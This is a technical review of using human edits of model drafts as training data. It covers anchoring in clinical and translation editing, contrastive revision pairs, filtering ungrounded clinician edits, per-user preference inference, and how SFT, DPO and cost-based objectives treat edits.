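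Effort is only part of the explanation, because a doctor can delete two paragraphs in seconds, even though edit distance counts every deleted word. The doctors may have thought the extra advice was useful, and Chen and colleagues found it generally acceptable. However, agreement between doctors on the content of a reply rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Doctors who would have written different replies sent similar ones after starting from the same text. Agreement among people who edit the same draft is therefore weak evidence that they share a standard.

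The missing instructions are especially worrying. In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors thought a draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the case was. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, explains that omissions may be hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Checking still helps a great deal, and the article cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

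Doctors in real hospitals vary widely in how they use drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it, but presumably these were the cases where the draft was good. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a physician who turned a 103-word draft into a 59-word reply, so some editors do resist the tendency to anchor on the draft.

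Editors may change less when a draft is fluent. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the model-written abstracts, and edited less when they found an abstract readable. Readable text may need less editing, but a false claim still needs correcting even if it is well written.

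#### Evidence from translation

Translation research has compared edited drafts with translations people wrote from scratch. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) measured word variety in both by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8.

In all six comparisons, across three datasets, the edited translations had less variety than the ones written from scratch, by 1.2% to 4.8%. The difference was statistically significant in five. Unedited machine translations had even less variety, by 2.9% to 10.9%, so the editors had restored only some of what the machine lost. In one dataset, some of the translators working from scratch were not professionals, and in another they had translated from a different language. The third dataset, Chinese news translated into English, has neither problem, and its edited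 translations had 4.8% less variety than the ones from scratch.

A translation with less variety isn't necessarily worse. Toral cites several studies in which edited translations had as few errors as translations from scratch, or fewer. But error counts don't measure which version readers prefer. In another study Toral describes, participants ranked edited translations of a software manual higher for accuracy but lower for style, and preferred the translations from scratch in 63% of choices. The editors had apparently corrected the mistakes but left the machine's style mostly unchanged.

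Anchoring also means that a log of edits can go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied 24,220 passages that an older system had translated from English into Hindi and people had then edited. The edited version was closer to the old system's draft in 55% of cases, closer to a newer language model's translation in 24%, and equally far from both in the rest. Without human translations from scratch, this doesn't show how much of the gap comes from anchoring, because the old system might already have written more like a human translator. But Dhaipule and colleagues describe the old edits as typically worse than the new model's output in most respects, and better only in a few, such as following the company's style guide. A developer who reuses those edits as examples of good writing may teach the new model some of the old system's habits.

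### Building preference pairs from revisions

Developers can also use revisions to make better comparisons. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that the two answers in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways that have nothing to do with why one is better. The better answer might be more accurate but also longer, more cheerful and full of bullet points. Training can reinforce any of these differences, so the model may learn to use bullet points rather than to be accurate. If the better answer is a light revision of the worse one, most of the irrelevant differences disappear.

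D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The model being trained writes an answer, which becomes the losing output. A stronger model revises it, and the revision becomes the winning output. The researchers prompt the stronger model to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. In one example, the revision changes a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and keeps the general outline of the answer. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

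To test the method, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo revised answers for CLAIR and chose the winners when Llama had written both answers.

| Dataset | The two answers in each pair | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
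| CLAIR | Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| Judged Llama answers | Two answers by Llama, one judged better | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judged answers by other models | Two answers by other models, one judged better | 18% | 1,203 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers | Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR gives the best contrasts "by a wide margin". Measured by shared tokens, it does beat the last two datasets by that much, but pairs of Llama's own answers were nearly as similar as CLAIR's. The 1,108-character difference between draft and revision is also large, given that the teacher was told to change as little as possible.

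They trained on each dataset with five objectives and saved the model 18 times during each run. The main test was MixEval-Hard, which has difficult questions with known answers, in its June and August 2024 versions. In the other test, AlpacaEval, a language model judges the answers, with an adjustment for length. The table shows the largest gain for each dataset across the five objectives, in percentage points.

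| Dataset | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |
| Judged Llama answers | 4.65 | 5.35 | 7.63 |
| Judged answers by other models | 2.70 | 4.80 | 2.94 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers | 2.45 | 5.05 | 6.99 |

Llama's score rose 7.65 points, from 41.45% to 49.10%, which closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4 Turbo. CLAIR led judged Llama answers by 3 points on the June questions, or about 30 of the 988 questions, but by only 0.6 points on the August questions. The judged answers did better than CLAIR on AlpacaEval. These scores come from the best of many saved models. When scores on the June questions were averaged over a whole training run, the best gain was 2.93 points for CLAIR and 1.60 for judged Llama answers.

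CLAIR's advantage also depended on the training objective. It did best with an objective that explicitly raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. With DPO, its best gain on the June questions was 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 from training on judged Llama answers.

Training on fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers tests whether CLAIR works simply because a stronger model wrote the preferred answers. With the objective that suited CLAIR best, this training made Llama worse on both versions of MixEval-Hard, even at its best checkpoint. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that CLAIR works mainly because of the close contrast between the paired answers.

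This is convincing only up to a point, because CLAIR is the only one of the four datasets that combines a close contrast with text from a stronger model. Training on judged Llama answers, which have nearly as close a contrast but lack the stronger text, led to lower scores on MixEval-Hard, so both the contrast and the stronger text probably matter. The gains were also uneven. Trivia questions accounted for about half of the net gain on the June test, while the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

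#### Revisions without a stronger writer

CH-Wang and colleagues used human annotators instead of a stronger model. The annotators marked passages in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave their reasons. The same Llama model then wrote the replacements itself, revising one disliked passage at a time to produce a chain of gradually improved answers.

Four human judges compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins.

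| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| The original answer and the version with its first fix | 1525 |
| The original answer and the final version | 1612 |
| Every version and the next one | 1634 |

The gap of 169 points between the best method and ordinary ranking means the better model would win about 73% of the time. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues also gave the models trained on revisions a head start by first fine-tuning them on the final versions. That step alone left the rating roughly unchanged at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

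Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they marked passages and ranked the answers, and 419 seconds when they only ranked them. A ranking takes a single click to record, but annotators had to read both long answers carefully in either case, so leaving out the marking saved little time.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, rather than people, wrote the revised text in these experiments. The models had no typing effort to save, and their prompts told them what to fix. The results support using closely matched pairs, but they don't show that everyday human edits, which are shaped by anchoring on the original text and by the editor's wish to save effort, would beat comparisons.

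### Where comparisons do better

A comparison removes the effort of writing from the decision. In the effort example, an editor with a λ of 0.5 stops at the light edit, even though they think the full rewrite is 2 points better. If the same editor sees both versions side by side, choosing either takes one click, so they will pick the rewrite, a preference their edit didn't show.

People can also recognise good answers that they couldn't have written. Someone who reads German well but writes it badly can choose the better of two letters to a landlord, but their corrections would be limited by their own German. The same is true of jokes and clever code. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, an editor's options include only what the editor can produce, while a comparison can include answers that nobody involved could have thought of. Comparisons lose this advantage when the annotator can't tell which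 answer is better, as with two plausible drug doses.

Comparisons also make it easy to reject a whole approach. Suppose a user asks how to get a dripping tap fixed. One answer explains how to replace the washer, and the other drafts a message to the landlord. A tenant who isn't allowed to touch the plumbing can reject the first approach with one click. If the same tenant had only the first answer to edit, they would have to delete all of it and start again, and would more likely close the window. The log would then contain no correction, or an unedited draft that looks like a success.

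Jeon and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is informative. If an application lets users either edit an answer or ask for a new one, a user who asks for a new one probably thinks the draft isn't worth repairing. A developer who keeps only the edits will miss the worst drafts.

The two signals can also work together. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a learner inferred what a person wanted from a robot moving around a grid. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly at first and then added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually gave a more precise answer. Using both worked better than using either alone. The simulated preferences had only three dimensions and there were no text edits, so this is only weak evidence about language models. Still, an edited output is partly a demonstration, so it would make sense to collect edits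 while a model is making obvious mistakes and add comparisons once the remaining differences are hard to put into words.

A developer can also use comparisons to check for anchoring, by showing readers an edited draft next to an answer that someone wrote without seeing the draft, and not telling them which is which. If readers often prefer the independent answer, as they did with the software manual, the editor has kept something from the draft that readers dislike.

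## Whose standard an edit follows

An edit shows what one person wanted changed, but not whether others would want the same change. Suppose a model drafts a doctor's note from a recording of a visit: "Patient has high blood pressure. Started lisinopril 10 mg." The doctor makes four changes before signing it.

| Change | Whose standard it follows | Should a general model learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| "10 mg" to "20 mg", the dose mentioned in the visit | Everyone's, because the draft got a fact wrong | Yes |
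| "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" | The medical profession's | Yes, for documents that doctors will read |
| Two sentences to two bullet points | This doctor's own taste | Only for this doctor, or when a user asks for it |
| Adds "potassium normal", from a lab result the model couldn't see | Nobody's, because the doctor simply knew more | No |

All four changes appear in the same edited note, and the log doesn't distinguish them. A developer who trains on the whole note teaches the model to get the dose right, but also to report potassium results it has never seen. The added result is still useful to the developer, because it suggests that the model needs access to the lab system.

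Whether a professional term is appropriate depends on the reader. "Hypertension" suits a note for other doctors but not a leaflet for patients, so the model has to learn both the word and when to use it.

### Professional norms in clinical notes

Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, looked for this kind of edit in real use. They compared 71,173 sections of notes drafted by a commercial AI scribe with the versions that 241 clinicians at a Californian health system signed. They used a dictionary of lay and clinical terms to search for sections where a lay term had disappeared and its clinical equivalent had appeared. They found 7,576 such swaps, including "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in 10 sections and "sugar" to "glucose" in 19.

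The clinicians mostly made the notes shorter. The number of lay terms fell by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%, so the balance between them barely changed. This gives little support to the paper's conclusion that clinicians consistently move notes from conversational towards clinical language. Clinicians swapped in a clinical term for only about 1% of the lay terms they deleted, and two of the most common swaps, "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", hardly make a note more clinical.

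Other professional norms are hard to tell apart from personal habits. A doctor who changes "has pneumonia" to "probably has pneumonia" might be following the profession's usual caution or a personal habit. The draft might also have overstated what the doctor said during the visit. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedges more often than they removed them. The pattern differed between specialties, which fits a professional norm. It also differed between software vendors, so some of these edits may have corrected overconfident drafts.

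### What professional writers changed in model prose

Creative writing has no dictionary of correct terms, so it is a harder test of whether professionals share a standard. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025, *Can AI writing be salvaged?*) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit model-written paragraphs, and called the resulting dataset LAMP.

GPT-4o turned published paragraphs into writing prompts. Most of the paragraphs were New Yorker fiction, with some travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) each answered about a third of the prompts, producing 1,057 paragraphs averaging 205 words. The writers marked faulty passages, rewrote or deleted them, and assigned each of their 8,035 edits to a category.

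| Category | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" became "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | One long sentence about a drunk friend became several short ones |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" became "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | A writer cut a realization that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" |
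| Purple prose | | Sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" became "She cried" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | | "whispered concerns among his colleagues" gave way to a list of ailments a doctor treated |
| Tense inconsistency | | "began to drift" became "drifted" |

The last three categories make up the remaining 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models, even though each was prompted to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

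The writers had different standards. They rated each draft from 1 to 10 before editing it, and one writer's median rating was 7 while another's was 2, although they mostly saw different paragraphs. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs and averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. That range is smaller than the one among Bryant and Ng's ten grammar annotators, but three people are too few to show how widely writers vary.

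### How far the writers agreed

Chakrabarty and colleagues say that professional writers agree about the faults of model-written text. In the main study, writers chose from seven categories of fault or selected "Other" and named a new one. They used "Other" only 10 times in 8,035 edits, and all later confirmed that the categories were complete.

This is weak evidence of agreement, because the researchers had trained the writers on the seven categories with examples, and picking a category from a list is quicker than inventing one. The category "Awkward word choice and phrasing" is also broad enough to cover almost any sentence a writer dislikes.

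The study that produced the categories is better evidence, because its eight writers described faults in their own words. They edited 25 paragraphs each, which gave about 1,600 edits and 50 different labels. Two of the researchers merged the labels into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it. All eight writers complained, unprompted, of clichés, redundant exposition and awkward wording. But a writer counted towards a category after raising it just once. The merging also hid some differences, for example by putting "Show don't tell" and "Fluff" in the same category.

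Writers can agree that clichés are bad without agreeing on which phrases are clichés. In the 50 shared paragraphs, on average about 57% of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another. How much agreement this shows depends on how much they marked, since if two people each mark half a page at random, about half of what one marks will also be marked by the other.

When the category also had to match, the figure fell to 23%. Writers who marked the same text therefore gave it the same category roughly 40% of the time. Random labelling at the overall rates would produce a match about 20% of the time, so the writers shared only a limited sense of what was wrong.

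One phrase from the shared paragraphs described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". All three writers marked it, two as a cliché and one as redundant exposition. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with a new image of the numbers "barreling over one another", and the third deleted it. A general model could reasonably learn from these edits to avoid the riddle simile, but not which of the three repairs to prefer.

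The standard also depends on the kind of writing being edited. Restating what the reader could infer is often useful in boiler instructions, though it is a fault in a New Yorker story. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may suit technical, journalistic and scientific writing less well.

### Which versions the writers preferred

Twelve of the 18 writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. They didn't know which was which, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each set, giving 600 rankings.

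| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by a model | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.51 |

Judges ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited paragraph last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate (Kendall's W of 0.505, where 0 is none and 1 is complete). As with second-pass acceptance in grammar correction, writers often approved of edits they would not have made themselves. But the judges came from the group that had learned the seven categories and made the edits, so the ranking shows what trained creative writers like and may not hold for other readers, who might not mind a cliché.

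To produce the model's edit, the model that had written the paragraph revised it, guided by examples of the writers' edits. It rewrote passages that a writer had marked in half of the sets and chose the passages itself in the rest. The average rank was 1.99 in both cases.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that what holds models back is rewriting weak passages, not finding them. But the paragraphs may have had so many weak passages that it hardly mattered which ones the model rewrote.

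The models were good at simplifying ornate prose but poor at adding detail. Writers could add detail because they were free to make it up. In one paragraph, a writer replaced the vague phrase "the unsaid words that floated between them" with the fact that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The draft hadn't mentioned a boyfriend. This is a good edit in a short story, but a model that learned to add facts to medical notes this way would be dangerous.

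### Edits that add what the model could not know

*Actionable Feedback* has the most direct evidence on this problem. Several of its researchers work at Abridge, a company whose software drafts clinical notes. The researchers used real edits to find out what clinicians change and simulated edits to train models.

The real edits came from 30,000 patient visits between 2023 and 2026, across more than 50 specialties and several American institutions. In each case, a commercial scribe had drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician had edited it. The researchers studied the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and plan, and identified two kinds of edit that make poor training targets:

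- Ungrounded edits change the clinical content in a way that the model's input doesn't support. They may well be true. The clinician might have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague.
- Personal edits reflect habits that vary between clinicians, such as using bullet points, expanding abbreviations or listing problems in a certain order.

A language model flagged 57% of the real notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers checked a random 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80%, which gives an estimate of 46% of all notes. With so few checked, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half, and even a third is too many for a developer to ignore. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits that the model failed to flag.

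#### How the researchers simulated and filtered the edits

Training used 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, drafted summaries of the hospital stays from the patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft, first in content and then in style, to match the summary that the patient's clinician had written.

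The added facts therefore came from real clinicians, but no clinician had edited the drafts. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated changes and judged all of them reasonable. But the simulated editor was probably much more thorough than a busy doctor, since it nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305.

To filter the edits, GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and split the difference into separate changes, each made for a single reason. It labelled each change as clinical or not, as grounded or ungrounded, and as one that most clinicians would make or a personal one. The researchers then had it undo the unwanted changes and keep the others. In the lisinopril example, this would remove "potassium normal" but keep the corrected dose, which would be lost if the whole note were discarded.

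#### What filtering achieved

They fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries, with and without filtering. For Qwen, they also tried removing only some of the ungrounded edits. In the table, "match" measures how well a summary's medical terms agree with those in the clinician's version. "Accuracy" is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the patient's notes support the summary.

| Qwen's training data | Match | Accuracy |
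|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| 75% removed | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| All ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made Qwen's summaries resemble the clinicians' more closely, but the summaries also contained much more content that the notes didn't support. Removing the edits that the notes didn't support restored almost all of the lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the added resemblance. The resemblance fell so little partly because the researchers had deleted unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries before measuring it, so a model that had learned to add such claims could gain little from them.

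The other two models also became less accurate after training on all the edits. Gemma's accuracy fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1, and Llama's fell more clearly, from 2.9 to 2.0. How much filtering helps depends on which model does the labelling. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.9.

Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for 10 admissions and reached similar conclusions. In 8 cases, they judged the original model better grounded than the one trained on all edits. In 9 cases, the model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original.

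A stricter filter that also removed personal edits brought no clear further benefit. The nurses rated the resulting model at least as well grounded as the original in only 6 of the 10 cases, and for Qwen and Llama, the match with clinicians' summaries improved less than with the first filter.

Bad labels are a likely reason. On a sample with similar numbers of personal and shared edits, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three nurse practitioners on 13 out of 25, about as often as chance would. The strict filter may therefore have removed many useful corrections. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25, which suggests that even people in the same profession can't always tell from a single edit whether their colleagues would have made it.

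### Inferring one user's taste

A series of edits by the same person is more revealing. If a user turns every summary into bullet points, the reason is easy to guess. CIPHER, the system built by Gao and colleagues, makes such guesses automatically:

1. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the earlier requests most similar to it, up to five in the best version for summaries.
2. It merges the preference descriptions stored with those requests and adds the result to the prompt.
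3. The model writes a draft, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit is large, a language model compares the draft with the edited version and describes a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the description with the request.

The model's weights stay the same, so the system doesn't need a separately trained model for each user. Because the descriptions are in plain English, a user can read them and correct any that are wrong.

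CIPHER searches for similar requests because the same person may want different things from different tasks. In the experiments, the simulated user's hidden preferences depended on the source of the text. The user wanted Wikipedia pages summarized as bullet points, news articles as children's stories, and film reviews as questions and answers. The user had five such preferences for summaries and four for emails, and CIPHER wasn't given the source of each text.

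Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with simpler systems that kept one description for all requests. The table shows the total edit distance, in tokens, over 200 requests.

| System | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, updated from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, using five similar requests | 32,974 | 10,058 |
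| The true preference, supplied in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but the user still had to edit at least five times as much as when the model was given the true preference. For summaries, its description of the user's preference was closest to the correct one 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The most common failure was in the last step, where the language model often didn't account for the user's preference for brevity.

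Summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing when the model used a single description of the user's preferences than when it learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wrong description moves the model further from what the user wants than no description does. A single description helped with emails, perhaps because the hidden email preferences had more in common. A friendly note and a polite report can share a good deal of wording, unlike a children's story and a list of bullet points.

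Even CIPHER sometimes mixed up a user's preferences for different sources. After 19 requests, its description of the user's preferences for Wikipedia pages combined bullet points with a "Narrative Q&A Style" that the user wanted only for other sources.

### Pooling edits from different users

The simulated user was one person with several preferences, but a log of edits by many people creates the same difficulty if it doesn't record who made them. Misra and colleagues distinguish learning from one person or group, which is personalization, from learning general preferences from an arbitrary set of people. They score a draft by its average edit distance over the edits that users might make. When users want opposite things, this average can be low even though nobody is satisfied.

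Suppose Ana wants 40-word summaries and Ben wants 200-word ones, and they make equal numbers of requests. For simplicity, assume that Ana only deletes words and Ben only adds them.

| Length of draft | Ana's changes | Ben's changes | Total | Who can send it unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 0 | 160 | 160 | Ana |
| 120 words | 80 | 80 | 160 | Nobody |
| 200 words | 160 | 0 | 160 | Ben |

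Every length from 40 to 200 words has the same total edit distance, so that measure gives a developer no reason to avoid the 120-word compromise, which both users always have to edit. A developer who predicts the ideal length by minimizing squared error will choose 120 words, because the squared errors add up to 80² + 80² = 12,800 there and 160² = 25,600 at either user's preferred length.

A model that learns the whole distribution of edited summaries avoids the compromise. But if its input doesn't identify the user, it writes a short summary half the time and a long one half the time, so each user gets the wrong length for half of their requests. Adding the user's identity to the input lets the model write 40 words for Ana and 200 for Ben, so neither has to change anything.

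How often each person uses the product also matters. If Ana makes two requests for every one of Ben's, average edit distance is lowest for 40-word summaries. The developer may mistake this for a general preference for short summaries, when the only reason is that Ana uses the product more.

People who edit heavily also have more influence on any measure that counts changed words. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 of their clinicians by how they edited. Four left every draft essentially unchanged, 175 made moderate changes and 28 made very large ones. If all the clinicians had written the same number of notes, the 28 heavy editors, 14% of the group, would have accounted for more than half of the overall reduction in clinical terms. Specialty didn't clearly explain who edited heavily, so much of the difference may be personal.

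To find the shared standard in a log, a developer should count how many different people make a change, not how often it appears. If Ana shortens a hundred summaries and Ben shortens none, the edits reflect Ana's taste. If both of them correct the same wrong date, it is probably a real mistake. But the count only measures agreement among the people in that log. Almost everyone in a hospital's log might change "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", and a model trained on those edits could start using the word with patients.

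## Training on an edit as a target, a preference or a cost

A developer can use each edit they keep to train a model in three ways. The edited output can serve as a target to imitate or as the preferred output in a comparison with the draft. The developer can also ignore its wording and use only the size of the edit, as a measure of how much work the draft caused. Misra and colleagues analyse all three, and the best choice depends largely on how the editor behaves.

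### The three objectives

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to output y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the edited output more probable by maximizing

log π(y' | x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the draft as well, and maximizes

log σ(β log(π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

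Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.

The third method has two steps. The developer first trains a cost model f to predict how much editing a draft will need, by minimizing

(f(x, y) − distance(y, y'))²

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write outputs with a low predicted cost. It minimizes the average, over the model's own outputs, of

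f(x, y) + β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model. The cost model may be badly wrong about outputs unlike the drafts in the log, so Misra and colleagues analyse a pessimistic version. Of the cost functions that fit the log reasonably well, this version uses the one that predicts the highest cost. They say it is impractical to compute in general.

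| Objective | Data it uses | Assumption about the editor | Effect of an unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | x and y' | The edited output is good | The draft becomes a target |
| DPO | x, y and y' | The edited output is better than the draft | None, because the two outputs are identical |
| Cost | x, y and the distance | A larger edit means a worse draft | The draft counts as perfect |

The three methods make different assumptions about the second editor's sentence in the landlord example, "Could you please fix the kitchen tap this week?" SFT treats the invented deadline as part of a good answer. DPO assumes only that the new sentence is better than the old one, which is probably true. Under the cost objective, the draft counts as seven times as bad with this editor's distance of 7 as with the first editor's distance of 1.

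The last column of the table can matter a great deal in practice. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024) trained models on machine translations that people had checked and, where needed, corrected. The editor had changed nothing in 57% of the 9,290 English-to-Russian examples. Training with only a preference objective makes no use of such examples, although they may be the best evidence of what a model already does well.

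### What a one-word edit teaches

Suppose the user changes "Please fix the bathroom tap as soon as possible" to "Please fix the kitchen tap as soon as possible", and each word is one token. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the words before it.

SFT therefore raises the probability of all nine words, eight of which the model wrote itself. The push on each word's score is 1 minus the word's current probability. If the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.2 and each retained word 0.9, the push is 0.8 for "kitchen" and 0.1 for each of the others. The eight retained words together then get as much training signal as the correction. In a 200-word answer with one changed word and the same probabilities, the retained words would get about 25 times as much as the correction.

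This is harmless if the retained words are good. But the user may have kept "as soon as possible" only because it wasn't worth changing, and SFT reinforces it anyway.

DPO depends on the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, which has three parts.

| Part of the sentence | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|
| "Please fix the" | Zero, because the words and everything before them are the same |
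| The room | The log-probability of "kitchen" minus that of "bathroom", both after "Please fix the" |
| "tap as soon as possible" | Usually not zero, because the same words follow different rooms |

The reference model's terms split the same way. The shared beginning cancels exactly, so DPO doesn't reward it, but the shared ending doesn't fully cancel because its probability depends on the edited word. For example, "tap" might have a probability of 0.5 after "kitchen" and 0.4 after "bathroom".

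DPO raises the probability of "kitchen" and lowers that of "bathroom", as the developer would want. But it also raises the probability of "tap" after "kitchen" and lowers it after "bathroom", although the user never objected to "tap". The two contexts are so similar that these last two changes should mostly offset each other.

If a user adds a greeting to the top of an email and changes nothing else, the two versions have no shared beginning, so every retained word appears in two different contexts. DPO raises the word's probability in the edited version and lowers it in the original. These two effects may offset less when the edit changes the context more, and an edit near the start changes the context for more of the text.

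An edit near the end has a different problem. Berger and colleagues point out that the few words after a long shared beginning have to account for the whole difference between the outputs. DPO can also become less accurate on nearly identical pairs, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) mentions a variant that adds a term to prevent this.

The cost objective uses none of this detail. The cost model is given the "bathroom" sentence with a cost of 1, but not the word "kitchen", so it has to infer from many other drafts that the room was the reason for the cost.

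#### Penalizing only the deleted words

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) had already proposed a way to give each word its own training signal. Its method, SALT, aligns the draft with the edited version and sorts the words into those the editor kept, deleted or added. In the paper's example, a model writes "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The editor kept "patient" and "aspirin", deleted "takes", "one" and "daily", and added "doesn't want to take".

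For kept and added words, SALT uses the ordinary likelihood loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word. For deleted words, it uses an unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which is large when the model gives the word a high probability. This loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1. In the tap example, SALT would lower the probability of "bathroom" but raise the probability of "tap", even after "bathroom", whereas DPO lowers the probability of "tap" in that position.

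Yao and colleagues tested SALT on doctors' and scribes' edits of model-written clinical notes, training on 70 notes from seven doctors. They measured word overlap with the edited notes on a scale from 0 to 1. A small GPT-2 model scored 0.394 with SALT, 0.381 with SFT, and 0.379 or 0.372 with DPO, depending on β. SALT's advantage is small, and in a similar experiment with another model, its lead over SFT was within the margin of error.

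The paper attributes DPO's lower score to its penalty on the entire draft, even though most of the draft's words also appear in the edited version. This is only partly right, because the terms for words before the first edit cancel in DPO's loss. The explanation works better for the words after that edit.

SALT's own weakness is that it penalizes deleted words even when nothing was wrong with them. In the tap example, the second editor removed "as soon as possible", which was a good phrase, and SALT would teach the model to avoid it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and they warn that after complex edits, alignment errors may lead SALT to penalize the wrong words.

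### When an edit behaves like a preference

Developers usually run DPO on pairs in which the model wrote both outputs and a person chose between them. In a pair made from an edit, the editor wrote the preferred output, so the same mathematics might not apply. Misra and colleagues show that it does if the editor satisfies what they call the balance equation.

They define the cost c(x, y) of a draft as the average edit distance over all the edits that users might make to it. The ideal model, π*, makes the best trade-off between low cost and staying close to the reference model:

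π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β)

The balance equation compares how often users change y into y' with how often they make the reverse change:

q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π*(y' | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose users change the "bathroom" sentence to the "kitchen" one 90% of the time, and mistakenly change "kitchen" to "bathroom" 10% of the time. Under the equation, the ideal model then writes "kitchen" nine times as often as "bathroom".

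A log can acquire a pair containing both sentences in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user changes it to y', or the model writes y' and the user changes it to y. The probability that y' is the winner is the first case's share of the total (leaving out x to keep the formula short):

P(y' wins) = π_ref(y) q(y' | y) / [π_ref(y) q(y' | y) + π_ref(y') q(y | y')]

By the balance equation, π*(y') and π*(y) can take the place of the two q terms. Substituting the definition of π* then makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

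P(y' wins) = σ((c(y) − c(y')) / β)

This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. DPO uses the same model. Here, an output has a higher score when users edit it less.

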